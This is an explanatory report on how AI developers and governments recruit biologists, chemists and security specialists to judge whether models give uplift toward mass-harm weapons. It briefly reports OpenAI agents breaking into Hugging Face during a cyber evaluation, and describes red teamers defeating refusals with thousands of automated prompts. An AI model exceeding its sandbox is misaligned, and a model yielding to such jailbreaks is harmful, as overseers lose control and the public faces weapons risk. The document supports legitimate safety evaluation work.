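# Recruiting biology, chemistry and cybersecurity experts for AI risk assessment

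## What biologists, chemists and security specialists are asked to judge

Companies that build large AI models, and the governments that oversee them, employ biologists, chemists, weapons specialists and computer-security professionals to assess whether a model would help someone cause mass harm. These specialists are usually called domain experts, because their professional knowledge is in those fields and not in machine learning. They are asked whether the model would make a harmful act easier, for whom, and at which step, rather than whether it is dangerous in general.

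A school example can introduce the vocabulary. Suppose teachers worry that a new chatbot will let pupils pass an essay on a set novel without reading the book. A threat model describes who might cause harm, the steps they would take, and which steps are hardest. In this case, the threat model might describe a pupil with one free weekend who has to find an argument, pick quotations, write the essay and then answer questions in class for five minutes, which is the hardest step. Uplift is how much better pupils who haven't read the book do with the chatbot than with the study guides and search engines they already had. If they would earn a B either way, the uplift is zero. An evaluation is a structured test of what the model can do, with a defined task and scoring rule, such as forty essay questions each marked out of twenty. In expert red teaming, an English teacher questions the chatbot as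 a lazy pupil might, then reports its answers.

The teachers don't want to leak this year's essay question, so they test the chatbot on another novel of similar difficulty. This is a proxy task, a harmless task chosen because it needs skills similar to those of the dangerous one. They also set a capability threshold, a level of performance at which they will change what they do. If half the non-readers pass, they will move the essay to the exam hall. The chatbot's maker may also publish its own test results with the product, in a report that AI developers call a system card.

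Real thresholds are less clear-cut than the school's. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) explains that the company switched on stricter protections for its model Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people who have basic scientific training make progress towards a weapon. Anthropic had not shown that the model would do this.

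### Easier than what, for whom, at which step

Researchers at Amazon and weapons specialists from the firm Nemesys Insights addressed all three parts of the question in one study, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). Non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks, some with an AI model and others with only a search engine. The study defined "for whom" by setting limits on participants' education. Participants in the chemistry part needed at least one college-level course in the subject but could not have finished a degree in it, while the nuclear part had no minimum.

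Experts who did not know which plans had been made with AI help scored them step by step. Technical specialists rated the accuracy and completeness of each step on an eleven-point scale and estimated its percentage chance of working. A separate panel of operational specialists estimated how likely security forces were to break up the plot during that phase. Both panels then estimated the chance that the whole plan would cause the mass casualties in the scenario (a hundred or more). A chemist can say with some confidence that a step is wrong, but estimating the chance that a half-trained stranger would succeed at it is much closer to guessing. Judgments of instruction quality and uplift can also differ. AI-assisted plans sometimes earned marks for instruction as good as an expert teacher's, but Gupta and colleagues confirmed material uplift only in the radiological field.

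Whether a model makes an attack "easier" can depend on what it is compared with. Amazon's baseline was public tools, chiefly web search. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) instead uses an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, and rates the Beam model's biological-weapons risk "Limited" because Beam added nothing material to that baseline. If the open model already helps a beginner far more than a search engine does, a new model can match it, count as adding nothing, and still be of real use to the beginner. Both baselines are defensible, since a would-be attacker can download the open model, but an expert who signs off on "no uplift" should know which baseline was used.

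The user's level of training matters just as much. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, distinguishes lowering the barriers for untrained people from increasing the maximum harm that trained people can cause. For a beginner, an expert judges whether the model's explanation would get them past the point where novices usually get stuck, which anyone who has taught a laboratory class can estimate. For a trained attacker, the expert judges whether the model offers something a good specialist would not have thought of. Probably only someone near the top of the field can tell, and even they may be unable to.

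Experts are not usually asked to judge how likely someone is to attempt an attack. *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which includes OpenAI's system card for that model, states that the red team assessed what the model could do and did not estimate the probability of someone using it to develop weapons. It also says that an attacker would need more than information, including equipment and controlled materials that are often difficult to get. A threat model is useful here because it shows which steps are hard, and help with an easy step adds little to the risk.

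### Why machine-learning staff cannot answer alone

Someone who has never done the work can't tell a wrong procedure from a right one. OpenAI's red teamers found that GPT-4 could shorten some research by several hours with no loss of accuracy. They also found answers that were too vague to use, impractical, or wrong in ways that would sabotage the person following them. The wrong answers "often appeared persuasive", and longer answers were more likely to contain mistakes. An engineer who reads a list of steps with times and temperatures sees a detailed answer and can't tell if one of the steps would ruin the batch.

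*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, 2026) describes how testers at Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) asked a chatbot for instructions for a biological weapon. When it refused, they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it complied. Getting past the refusal took machine-learning skill, but judging whether the instructions would have worked takes a microbiologist. Even a microbiologist sometimes can't tell from reading alone, and SecureBio, a nonprofit that builds biology tests for AI models, has checked AI-written procedures in a laboratory, as Cai described in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*.

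Part of the difficulty is tacit knowledge, skill that people learn by practice and that written instructions do not fully convey. *It's time we took chem out of chem bio*, an essay on the forum LessWrong by a recent chemistry PhD, gives examples such as a cracked piece of glassware that changes what the chemist must do next, or a spot that sits too high on a test plate, which an experienced chemist understands at once. In *Security challenges by AI-assisted protein design* (2024), Margaret Kosal of Georgia Tech argues that anyone who has done experimental chemistry is familiar with the huge gap between predicting a molecule and making and characterising it, and that the gap is wider for a compound nobody has studied.

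The people who run the tests disagree about how much protection that gap gives. In a small pilot by Anthropic, beginners with only the internet did surprisingly well at basic laboratory work, but this is weak evidence because the pilot involved just eight people doing simple procedures. Stronger evidence comes from UK AISI, whose internal studies found that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a chatbot's help, and that models beat PhD-level experts at troubleshooting, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. If those findings hold up, a beginner's inexperience is less of a safeguard than many laboratory scientists would expect. Scientists are still needed to choose the procedures and decide what counts as doing them properly.

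### What each field lets a tester try

In September 2026 the Financial Times asked outside evaluators how testing differs between fields (the article also ran in The Irish Times as *Artificial intelligence*). Jasper Götting, who runs SecureBio's AI research, thinks a sudden improvement in a model's cyber skills is easy to spot, but that spotting one in biology would typically take expensive, slow laboratory experiments. "You can't test biology end to end," said Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biology at the US think tank RAND, because the last step would be a person building a bioweapon.

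A cyber tester can build a practice network, hide a file in it and see whether the model reaches the file. The model carries out a real intrusion against a simulated target, and software can score the test and repeat it a thousand times overnight. Security specialists still have to judge whether the practice network resembles a defended one, and the network has to stay sealed off from outside systems. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation, as the nonprofit evaluator METR reported after investigating that August.

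Biologists can only judge indirectly how much an AI model would help a threat actor in the laboratory. They can set a quiz, have people write plans and mark them, or watch beginners do harmless laboratory work that needs similar manual skills. Anthropic acknowledges that these tests measure different things and that none of them shows a real threat actor at work. Testers can more directly check the parts of biology that are done on a computer. RAND has studied whether AI agents, meaning models that can operate software and carry out tasks, reduce the deep expertise normally needed to use specialised biological design tools. Anything an agent designs would still have to work in a living cell, which testers can't check as directly.

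Biology has the most indirect tests of the three fields, which is awkward because it also has the worst possible outcome. Anthropic gives it priority on the grounds that a virus can spread far beyond its first target, and that cheaper gene synthesis and standard kits have reduced some of the practical obstacles.

Chemical and explosives risks fall between biological and cybersecurity risks in how fully they can be tested. A toxic chemical does not reproduce, so the harm is limited by the amount somebody makes and releases. The LessWrong essay concludes that scale matters enormously, because making milligrams in a flask is a different problem from making tonnes in a plant. Small tests are also less dangerous for this reason, and a licensed laboratory can make a gram of a toxic chemical. Licensed ranges routinely set off explosives. But nobody will release a gas in a station as a test, so the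 last steps of a chemical plot are as untestable as those of a biological one. The Financial Times article cites University of Cambridge research on Boko Haram militants who have already used chatbots in weapons engineering, including the design of explosive devices.

The essay's author complains that chemistry, despite its middle position, gets little separate attention, and thinks that biologists write too many of the "chem-bio" tests. The author also doubts that asking a model about 500 dangerous chemicals reveals much, because knowing that a compound is toxic is very different from being able to plan a synthesis, rescue a failed reaction or scale it up. *Beam Model Technical Report* supports the complaint for at least one developer, which ran a trial with human participants for biology but used a public set of multiple-choice questions for chemistry. The report warns that a high score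 on those questions does not by itself demonstrate the ability to make a weapon. Several people who work on biological risk pointed the Financial Times to Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that killed 13 people on Tokyo trains in 1995, though that attack used a chemical weapon, the nerve gas sarin.

### Who does the testing

Developers usually test a model first, because they have it before anyone else, and governments test it next. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Amazon all do some of the testing themselves. UK AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, has a Chem Bio team in which virologists and bacteriologists work with machine-learning engineers and behavioural scientists, according to one of its job advertisements. Anthropic says governments have knowledge that companies lack about what hostile groups plan and intend.

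The American counterpart has had three names in three years. It began in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the standards agency NIST. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and shifted its focus towards competitiveness and foreign threats, as Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* reported. By the autumn of 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name matches a presidential order telling agencies to drop the words "artificial intelligence", which Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) describes. The centre has throughout continued testing with companies that volunteer their models. CAISSI lists separate Cyber and Chem/Bio teams, and the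 first task it lists for Chem/Bio is computational work such as predicting and designing biological molecules. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's.

Nonprofits and contractors also contribute. SecureBio supplies tests to developers and, according to its *2025 in Review*, has briefed CAISI staff working on biology standards. RAND does its own studies. Red Queen Bio tests models for developers as an outside evaluator, and Nemesys Insights provided the weapons expertise for Amazon's study.

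### From an inverted drug model to in-house teams

One episode that drew officials' attention to these risks began when Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small drug-discovery company in North Carolina, was invited to speak at a Swiss government conference on how AI for drug discovery might go wrong. The company's software generated candidate drug molecules, rewarding predicted medical activity and penalising predicted toxicity. Its chief executive, Sean Ekins, and his colleague Fabio Urbina changed the software to reward predicted toxicity instead. In under six hours it produced 40,000 molecules that met their threshold, including known chemical warfare agents and many new structures that it predicted to be even more toxic. In a 2022 paper written with Filippa Lentzos and Cédric Invernizzi, they said of misuse, "The thought had never previously struck us." Ekins's *Dual Use of Artificial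 Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* reproduces the paper's opening page.

*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of AI in cancer drug design, notes that the chemists showed how easily someone could redirect a drug-design system, but not that the molecules were toxic, because nobody made any. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, objected in Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* that in past weapons programmes, theory repeatedly failed in practice. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins replied, in effect, that generating candidates so quickly could still speed things up. Both can be right, since Fertig is talking about the design step and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley about everything after it. Officials took notice, and Ekins lists contacts that year with the White House, the Defense Department's threat-reduction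 agency and the FBI.

In August 2022, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to question GPT-4, including chemists, biosecurity researchers and security professionals. Britain and the United States set up their institutes in November 2023, and AISI (2024) published its first technical results in May 2024, covering cyber, chemical and biological capabilities. In 2025 and 2026, more of the work moved to permanent in-house teams. For example, UK AISI's Chem Bio team was taking applications for a new position until 6 September 2026.

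## Who counts as an expert

Roughly five kinds of expertise matter for assessing AI risk, and most people have only one or two of them. For example, a professor who last did lab work twenty years ago and a technician who has grown cell cultures every week since leaving college are both experts in biology, but each would do badly at some questions the other finds easy.

### Five kinds of expertise

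Academic knowledge of a field comes from a doctorate and years of reading. People who have it can tell whether a model's claims are true, whether they are already in textbooks and whether its ideas are new. They are well suited to assessing what a model could add for a trained scientist, but less suited to judging whether a beginner could follow its instructions.

Checking a laboratory procedure written by an AI model takes bench skill, which comes from doing laboratory work and doesn't always come with a doctorate. An experienced bench scientist can spot the step where students usually go wrong, or a warning the model left out. But someone who has only made small amounts of a substance has little basis for judging whether an attacker could produce a lot of it or turn it into a weapon.

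People who have worked on weapons, or on defending against them, know more about those later stages and about the obstacles that stopped real programmes. Their knowledge of laboratory methods may be out of date, and a career spent studying state programmes may not help them predict what one person in a garage would try.

Intelligence analysts who study attackers know which groups have looked into chemical or biological weapons, what money and helpers they had, and how the police caught them. They can judge whether a threat model describes a plausible attacker and where a plot would probably be discovered, but not whether the chemistry is right.

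Offensive security practitioners break into computer systems with the owner's permission. They can judge whether a model's attack would work on a properly defended network. To say what would happen after an intruder took over a water-treatment plant's controls, they would need help from an engineer who knows the plant.

Amazon's study is good evidence that one kind of expert can't replace another. Gupta and colleagues set separate entry criteria for their technical and operational panels. Technical experts needed a PhD in the relevant field (finished or nearly so), specific weapons expertise or, for the radiological and nuclear parts, decades of technical work at a reactor. Operational experts needed a PhD on how terrorists or organised criminals work, substantial peer-reviewed research on the subject, or significant experience, typically ten years or more, in military, intelligence or police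 work. In chemistry, the technical scores showed no uplift, but the operational scores for plans that people had revised with the model's help came close to the study's threshold, a result that a panel made up only of chemists would have missed.

People who haven't finished a PhD can reasonably count as experts, because a student in the last year of a doctorate often has more recent bench experience than their supervisor.

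### Knowledge that is hard to write down

Research on tacit knowledge explains why people can have book learning without bench skill. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, wrote in the 1960s that "we can know more than we can tell". Harry Collins, a sociologist at Cardiff University, studied laboratories trying to copy a new type of laser in the early 1970s. None managed it from published papers alone, and the successful ones had been in contact with people who had already built one.

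Collins later distinguished several kinds of tacit knowledge. Some knowledge is unwritten only because people kept it secret or didn't think it worth mentioning. Some is physical, like the ability to balance on a bicycle. Some belongs to a community, and newcomers pick it up by spending time among its members. *Studies of Expertise and Experience* (Collins, 2016) treats expertise in general as something people acquire in this last way. These differences matter a good deal for AI risk, because a chatbot trained on enough laboratory conversation could pass on the unmentioned tips but can't give anyone manual skill.

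OpenAI has tried to test for some of this with multiple-choice questions written with the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) distinguishes "tacit knowledge" questions, which should be obscure to anyone outside the field, from "troubleshooting" questions, which only people who have tried the procedure should be able to answer. All the models tested in August 2025 scored above 63%, the 80th-percentile score among PhD experts, but none beat the experts' consensus score of 80%. Because multiple-choice questions can only cover knowledge that can be written down, the test probably measures the unmentioned tips fairly well and manual skill hardly at all.

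*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) reports that models can learn from experts' answers and actions and write out the pattern behind them as decision steps that novices can use. If that holds in laboratory science, some tacit knowledge will be less of a barrier than the older literature suggests. The method still needs examples of expert behaviour, and there should be very few public examples for weapons work.

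### What weapons programmes teach

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to bioweapons*, argues from the American and Soviet bioweapons programmes that gathering the right information and expertise did not guarantee a working weapon, because success also depended on intangible factors such as how well an organisation passed knowledge between its scientists. According to an Arms Control Association review of her later book, she associates the Soviet programme after 1972 with compartmentalised knowledge and very little creativity. ISSF's *Roundtable 9 3*, in which other scholars discuss the book, adds that secrecy and rigid planning led Soviet staff to concentrate on "correct" procedures and even to fake results.

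Kathleen Vogel, who studied scientists from a former Soviet bioweapons facility in Kazakhstan, doubts that existing ideas of tacit knowledge are good enough to base policy on. In *Bioweapons proliferation*, she calls for new ways to measure how such scientists' skills erode. This matters for recruitment because an expert's weapons experience may be thirty years old.

Some people with first-hand experience of state biological weapons programmes are still of working age. There seems to be no public count of them, but their ages can be roughly estimated from the programmes' dates. The American offensive programme ended in 1969, so someone who joined it at 22 in its last year would be about 79 now. The Soviet programme continued after Moscow signed the 1972 treaty banning such weapons and lasted until about 1992, so a scientist who was 25 at the end would be about 59. It is doubtful that a company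 in San Francisco could hire these veterans, and many will have known only one compartment of the work.

The argument is much weaker for chemical weapons. The United States finished destroying its declared stockpile only in 2023, and defence laboratories can still lawfully handle small amounts of these agents to test protective equipment. The argument fails for explosives and cybersecurity, because people in those trades use their skills every week.

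The argument also assumes that assessors most need experience of a state programme. In Amazon's chemical, biological and radiological scenarios, the attacker was one man with $7,500. A veteran of a state weapons factory knows a lot about production at scale but may know little about the mistakes such a man would make.

### Being able to do it and being able to talk about it

If few people have done the thing itself, it matters whether someone who hasn't can still judge it well. Collins and his colleague Robert Evans think so, within limits. They distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do a field's work, from interactional expertise, fluency in its language without that ability. Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, say that nobody can learn a practice from conversation, but that a person can learn to understand it that way. They think this understanding can be as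 good as a practitioner's for making technical judgements.

The idea grew partly out of the years Collins spent among physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves. In 2000 he argued with the director of the LIGO detector project about whether a 40-metre prototype had taught the team enough about noise to build machines four kilometres long. In the test that he and Evans devised, a real expert questions several people, including the outsider, and tries to tell who is who. Physics World's *Spot the physicist* likens it to a Turing test. They also ran such tests with blind people, expecting to find the limit of what someone can learn from talk alone, and were surprised not to find it.

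Reading papers is not enough to reach this level. *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009), a set of notes on the pair's earlier book, lists knowledge from a field's literature as a lower grade of expertise that may miss what the field considers important. Collins and Evans also suggest that fluency fades without regular contact with practitioners. In its strongest form, their claim is that no language test can distinguish a fluent outsider from a practitioner, but they call this a conjecture that may be wrong. Some critics reject the idea and argue that all deep understanding must rest on practice. Collins and Evans respond to this argument in *A thousand words* (2016).

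For AI assessment, the theory supports having written answers marked by a biosecurity specialist who has spent years among bench scientists, because marking is a judgement made in language. It gives less support to having that person explain why a novice's experiment failed. It also doesn't help an employer whose experts disagree. A review in American Scientist makes the general point that the theory doesn't explain how a juror or an official should decide between conflicting experts.

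### What job advertisements ask for

Employers have begun to recruit by type of harm. In July 2026, Axios' *Help wanted* counted 32 openings at Anthropic for staff to prevent misuse, including analysts covering chemicals and explosives, nuclear weapons and cybercrime.

Five job advertisements set out their criteria in detail. Two are from government bodies. The AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist (Virologist), Chem-Bio* was open in August 2026, and CAISI's *Biologist, Lead for Large Language Model Chemical-Biological Security Evaluations* dates from May 2026. The other three are Anthropic's *Policy Manager, Chemical Weapons and High Yield Explosives* (2026) and *Research Engineer / Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Cyber)*, and OpenAI's *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist*.

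| Post | Education | Domain experience | Experience with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, virologist | PhD in virology or a close field, or equivalent practical experience | Deep work on pathogens or applied microbiology; biosecurity risk assessment | Fluency; need not be a machine-learning researcher |
| CAISI, biologist | Degree in biology, chemistry or a related field, or equivalent courses plus experience | Covered by the AI requirement | A year of chemical and biological evaluations of AI |
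| Anthropic, chemical weapons and explosives | Bachelor's degree or equivalent; PhD listed as a good fit | 5–8 years or more in weapons or explosives defence listed as a good fit | None listed |
| OpenAI, biosafety | No degree named | At least 8 years of technical CBRN work listed as a good fit | "Nice to have" |
| Anthropic, cyber | Bachelor's degree or equivalent experience | Deep security expertise listed as a good fit | Research with AI agents listed as a good fit |

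The British post treats laboratory experience as optional, listing it among the things strong candidates "may also have". This is surprising for a job that involves reasoning about tacit knowledge and telling scientifically meaningful output from the "merely plausible-sounding". The take-home exercise partly makes up for this, because applicants have to apply their expertise to a problem and then discuss the result with one of the institute's specialists. That should reveal more about their ability than a certificate would.

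CAISI accepts a wide range of degrees, and one in agriculture or natural resource management can qualify, but its other criteria are strict. Applicants must have spent a year on chemical and biological security evaluations of AI systems, at a senior grade or its equivalent, and hold a current top-secret clearance. Few organisations run such evaluations, so the advertisement probably reaches people who already have a similar job and rules out most practising biologists.

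Anthropic's chemical post covers toxic agents, explosives and the use of explosives in dirty bombs. These are separate specialisms, and one person is unlikely to be equally strong in all of them. OpenAI's post gives the most weight to thinking like an attacker. OpenAI asks for an "adversarial mindset" and counts intelligence analysis, or casework involving malicious actors, as relevant experience. An applicant could therefore bring both scientific knowledge and knowledge of attackers, though people with both must be rare.

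### What the EU Code requires

The European Commission published its *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI) in July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code's safety and security chapter applies to the most advanced models, and the experts who led the drafting assumed it would cover only about 5 to 15 providers. The Commission was due to begin enforcing the underlying rules on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

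Companies that sign the Code promise that their evaluation teams will combine technical expertise with knowledge of the risk in question. The Code lists qualifications that would indicate either:

- a PhD, recognised peer-reviewed publications, or equivalent research or engineering experience relevant to the risk;
- having designed a published evaluation method for the risk that is peer-reviewed or widely used;
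- three years' work in a directly relevant field, or equivalent experience if the field is new.

The list is only indicative and does not distinguish between kinds of expertise. A virologist who works only with computer models would qualify, as would a laboratory manager with three years in the job. The Code also calls for evaluators who are at least as good at drawing out an AI model's abilities as the people who might misuse it. Someone on the team must therefore know what those people can do, but the list doesn't mention this knowledge.

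The standard for outside evaluators is higher in one respect, because they need significant expertise in the risk as well as skill and experience in evaluating models. Signatories must use such evaluators unless the new model is similar to or safer than one already judged acceptable, or unless an early search finds nobody qualified. The Code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of such a search. Qualified people are scarce in biology and chemistry, so the second exemption could matter a great deal. A company that relies on it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

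### Three hard cases

A virologist who has never handled the pathogen in question would meet the British institute's criteria and the EU's. Many techniques carry over between related viruses, so she can judge most of what a beginner would find difficult. But OpenAI's definition implies that she wouldn't know the answers to troubleshooting questions about that pathogen, because she has never tried the procedure. If she has worked closely with people who have tried it, Collins and Evans would trust her judgement further than their critics would. A sensible employer would use her for general laboratory questions, ask her to mark answers that go beyond her experience, and send those to someone who has worked with the pathogen. Rejecting everyone without that experience would leave very few reviewers for the most dangerous pathogens.

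A retired defence chemist who has never used a language model fits Anthropic's description of a good candidate but not CAISI's. He can spot a faulty synthesis at once, but he may ask the model one blunt question, get a refusal or a vague reply, and conclude that it is harmless. Someone else should question the model while he marks the answers. The EU's rule allows this because it applies to the team as a whole. If he retired long ago, Vogel's question about how fast skills like his erode also applies.

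A self-taught exploit writer, who writes programs that take advantage of software flaws, may be the easiest expert to assess, despite having no degree. Anthropic's cyber post accepts equivalent experience, and it counts a record in hacking competitions or in bug bounties, which are payments for reporting flaws. An employer can check her skill directly by testing whether her exploits work, but it is much harder to check a claim to understand biological weapons. She would also meet the EU's criteria with equivalent engineering experience or three years' relevant work. Her record is little evidence of whether she can predict the damage from an attack on a hospital or a power grid, so the team would need people who run them to make those predictions.

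## How experts are found and engaged

A company hiring exploit writers can look up their competition records. Virologists and retired defence chemists are harder to find, because nobody publishes rankings of people who can spot a faulty laboratory procedure. AI developers started by writing to people they already knew of. They have since tried open calls, specialist firms, bounties and, increasingly, hiring experts as employees. Governments can also borrow experts from their other agencies. The recruitment route largely determines how many hours an expert spends with a model, which version they see, and which experts never hear about the work.

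### Invitations

OpenAI recruited more than 50 people to test GPT-4. It chose and contacted them because of their earlier research or experience in an area of risk, rather than taking applications. The *GPT-4 System Card* lists the 13 main fields they came from, including biorisk, chemistry, nuclear risks and cybersecurity, as well as law, economics and education. An even split would have given each field about four people. The Financial Times (2023), which interviewed some of the testers, reported that each spent between 10 and 40 hours on the model over several months. On those figures, biology may have had 40 to 160 hours of expert testing in total, though the real split could have been quite uneven.

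The testers worked first with early versions that had very few safety measures, and later with versions closer to the one OpenAI released. OpenAI avoided the raw "base" model, which has only learned to continue text, because its domain experts struggled to get useful results from it. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes the trade-off more generally. Testing a very early version reveals the first signs of a new ability but can understate what the finished model will do. The released product has every safeguard, including the monitoring that catches abusive users, but attackers can already use it by the time it is tested.

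OpenAI acknowledged that its testers tended to have advanced degrees or industry careers, and ties to English-speaking Western countries. It also thought that its way of finding people favoured the risks that academics and AI firms already had in mind. A tester's country matters even in chemistry, because what someone can buy without attracting attention varies a lot between countries, and so do the groups that might try. Choosing people for their earlier research also tends to pass over technicians, who often know best where beginners go wrong.

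A later campaign, for GPT-4o in 2024, was much wider. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, more than 100 outside testers from 29 countries, who together spoke 45 languages, had access from early March to late June. GPT-4o could hold a spoken conversation, and Ahmad and colleagues explain that later tests of this ability drew on the testers' range of voices and accents. That is a good reason to recruit widely, but the group's breadth doesn't show how many testers could judge a chemical synthesis.

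By 2025 OpenAI was also inviting specialists to do a narrower job. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes a panel who worked through their own biological scenarios from start to finish with GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer. They used "helpful-only" models, which OpenAI trains to answer any request. This avoids both earlier problems, because these models are easy to talk to and don't refuse. The panel then completed surveys, rating how much the model would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice. Good biologists can do this work even if they have no skill at tricking chatbots. OpenAI calls it "probing" and reserves "red teaming" for attempts to break particular safeguards.

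### The open call

In 2023 OpenAI invited domain experts anywhere in the world to apply to its Red Teaming Network, a standing pool of testers that it could call on at any stage of a model's development. Applicants had to have demonstrated expertise in a relevant field and be free of conflicts of interest, but they did not need technical ability or experience with AI. OpenAI also looked for people who spoke more than one language fluently and people from under-represented groups and regions. Its list of 26 fields of interest, which it described as incomplete, included biology, chemistry and cybersecurity but no field devoted to weapons or biosecurity.

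Members could give as little as five hours a year. OpenAI chose people for each project, which tested either a new model or one already in use. It said it would favour new perspectives in later rounds, so a member could wait a long time between projects. OpenAI paid members for the hours they worked, and they worked under a non-disclosure agreement.

Five hours is not long for someone who has never used a language model, but a retired defence chemist could mark quite a few answers in that time if OpenAI's staff asked the questions. OpenAI's call for experts would have suited him better than most job advertisements do, and it could reach people nobody at the company had heard of. Its weakness was that a pool spread over 26 fields may include only one or two experts on a given weapon.

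The call closed on 1 December 2023. OpenAI told applicants that it might reopen the call "in the near future", but its page for the network still gives the 2023 closing date and announces no later round. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), filed that April, still described the company's red teaming as drawing on the network. Its longer account of outside testing that November covers expert panels and independent laboratories but doesn't mention the network by name. Most likely, OpenAI kept the people it had and put its effort into closer relationships with fewer of them.

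### Specialist firms and nonprofits

Anthropic worked closely with experts from early on. In 2023 it engaged the consultancy Gryphon Scientific to examine its models. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Threats Red Teaming for AI Safety*, biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours over six months questioning the model about topics such as how to design and acquire biological weapons. This gave them time to learn how to converse with it and get past its refusals. Anthropic built them a secure interface without the monitoring and enforcement tools that cover its public products.

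So one developer probably bought about as much expert time on biology alone as OpenAI had on GPT-4 at the highest estimate above. Anthropic said it worked this way because the answers were likely to be sensitive, so it wanted trusted partners with strong information security. A consultancy can offer that because it has already checked its staff and can be held to a contract. Individual experts take part by working for the firm or by being known to it.

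Even with more time and better experts, an assessment may not give a clear answer. When Anthropic brought in biodefence specialists to examine Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its *Strategic Warning for AI Risk* described their conclusions as mixed, with some seeing improvements in the model's knowledge of certain aspects of weaponisation. A developer that hires a firm should ask to see how the firm's specialists disagreed, because a single agreed report can easily hide their differences.

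Some outside organisations bring their own tests as well as their own people. For GPT-5, OpenAI's measures included a virology test from SecureBio, and the security firm Irregular published an assessment. OpenAI gave outside evaluators early versions of the model. Those working on biology and cybersecurity tested it with and without its safety measures, and several other groups could read the reasoning the model wrote before answering. Where necessary, OpenAI agreed not to store data from the tests. This presumably matters most to groups whose questions are sensitive or would become useless if the model were later trained on them.

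Reviewing another team's work takes fewer resources than repeating it. Before OpenAI released the open-weight gpt-oss models, it retrained them to be as dangerous as it could, to see what a malicious user might achieve. Few organisations outside the large developers have the computing equipment to repeat that. Outside assessors therefore spent several weeks going through OpenAI's methods and results and recommending changes. OpenAI adopted some and gave reasons for rejecting the others. Such reviewers can catch a badly designed biology test, but they have to trust that OpenAI ran the experiment as described.

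These arrangements favour the small number of organisations that employ both domain experts and machine-learning staff. SecureBio, Red Queen Bio and a few others do this work for many models, and their staff become very good at it. But several developers may rely on the same handful of biologists. If those biologists share a mistaken belief about which step of an attack is hardest, their clients will probably adopt it.

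### Marketplaces and bounties

Expert-labour marketplaces such as Mercor sign up scientists, doctors and lawyers and supply them to AI developers by the hour. Applicants upload a CV and usually do an interview with an AI system. Projects can last a few days or several months, and much of the work is writing questions and marking answers to train or test models. Experts may see only the task, without learning which model it is for.

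Marketplaces are a quick way to find forty organic chemists. They select for qualifications that can be checked remotely and for people who are free in the evenings. An online interview can show that an applicant knows chemistry, but it is a poor way to find out whether they would keep a dangerous answer secret. Marketplaces therefore seem better suited to writing harmless proxy tasks than to questioning a model that has no safeguards.

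Bounty programmes pay outsiders who find a way past a model's protections, and OpenAI runs one for biology. People can apply, or OpenAI can invite experts it already knows. The OpenAI biosafety specialist whose post is described above reviews the applications and sends the invitations. Before OpenAI makes an award, the specialist also does a final review of the biological risk in each eligible submission, looking at how severe and how new the finding is. This review is needed because a bounty attracts people who are good at breaking safeguards, many of whom will not be biologists.

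OpenAI's ordinary bug bounty, for flaws in its computer systems, is much more open. It runs through Bugcrowd, a platform that connects companies with freelance security researchers, and OpenAI says it welcomes anyone acting in good faith. The difference is reasonable, because OpenAI can fix a software flaw once someone reports it but can't make a person forget something dangerous they have learned about a pathogen.

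### Borrowing and hiring by governments

Governments can draw on weapons experts they already employ. The main American arrangement is the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which the US AI Safety Institute set up in November 2024. It brought together specialists from the defence, energy, homeland security and health departments, including ten of the Energy Department's national laboratories. Specialists join through their agencies rather than by applying from outside, and they keep their normal jobs.

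Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reported that agreements signed in May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI let evaluators from across government take part through the taskforce. The evaluators can test models before and after release and can work in classified settings, and developers frequently supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed. This channel probably gives people with first-hand weapons knowledge the best access to models. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, but that total covers every subject and doesn't show how much time borrowed chemists and biologists contributed.

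In a secondment, a scientist works for the testing body for a fixed period and then returns to their employer. The British institute mentions secondment as one of the ways people join. It suits laboratory scientists, whose practical skills fade if they are away from laboratory work for long. A government laboratory can also work with a developer as an institution. In 2024, for example, Los Alamos National Laboratory agreed to work with OpenAI on a study of AI assistance in the laboratory.

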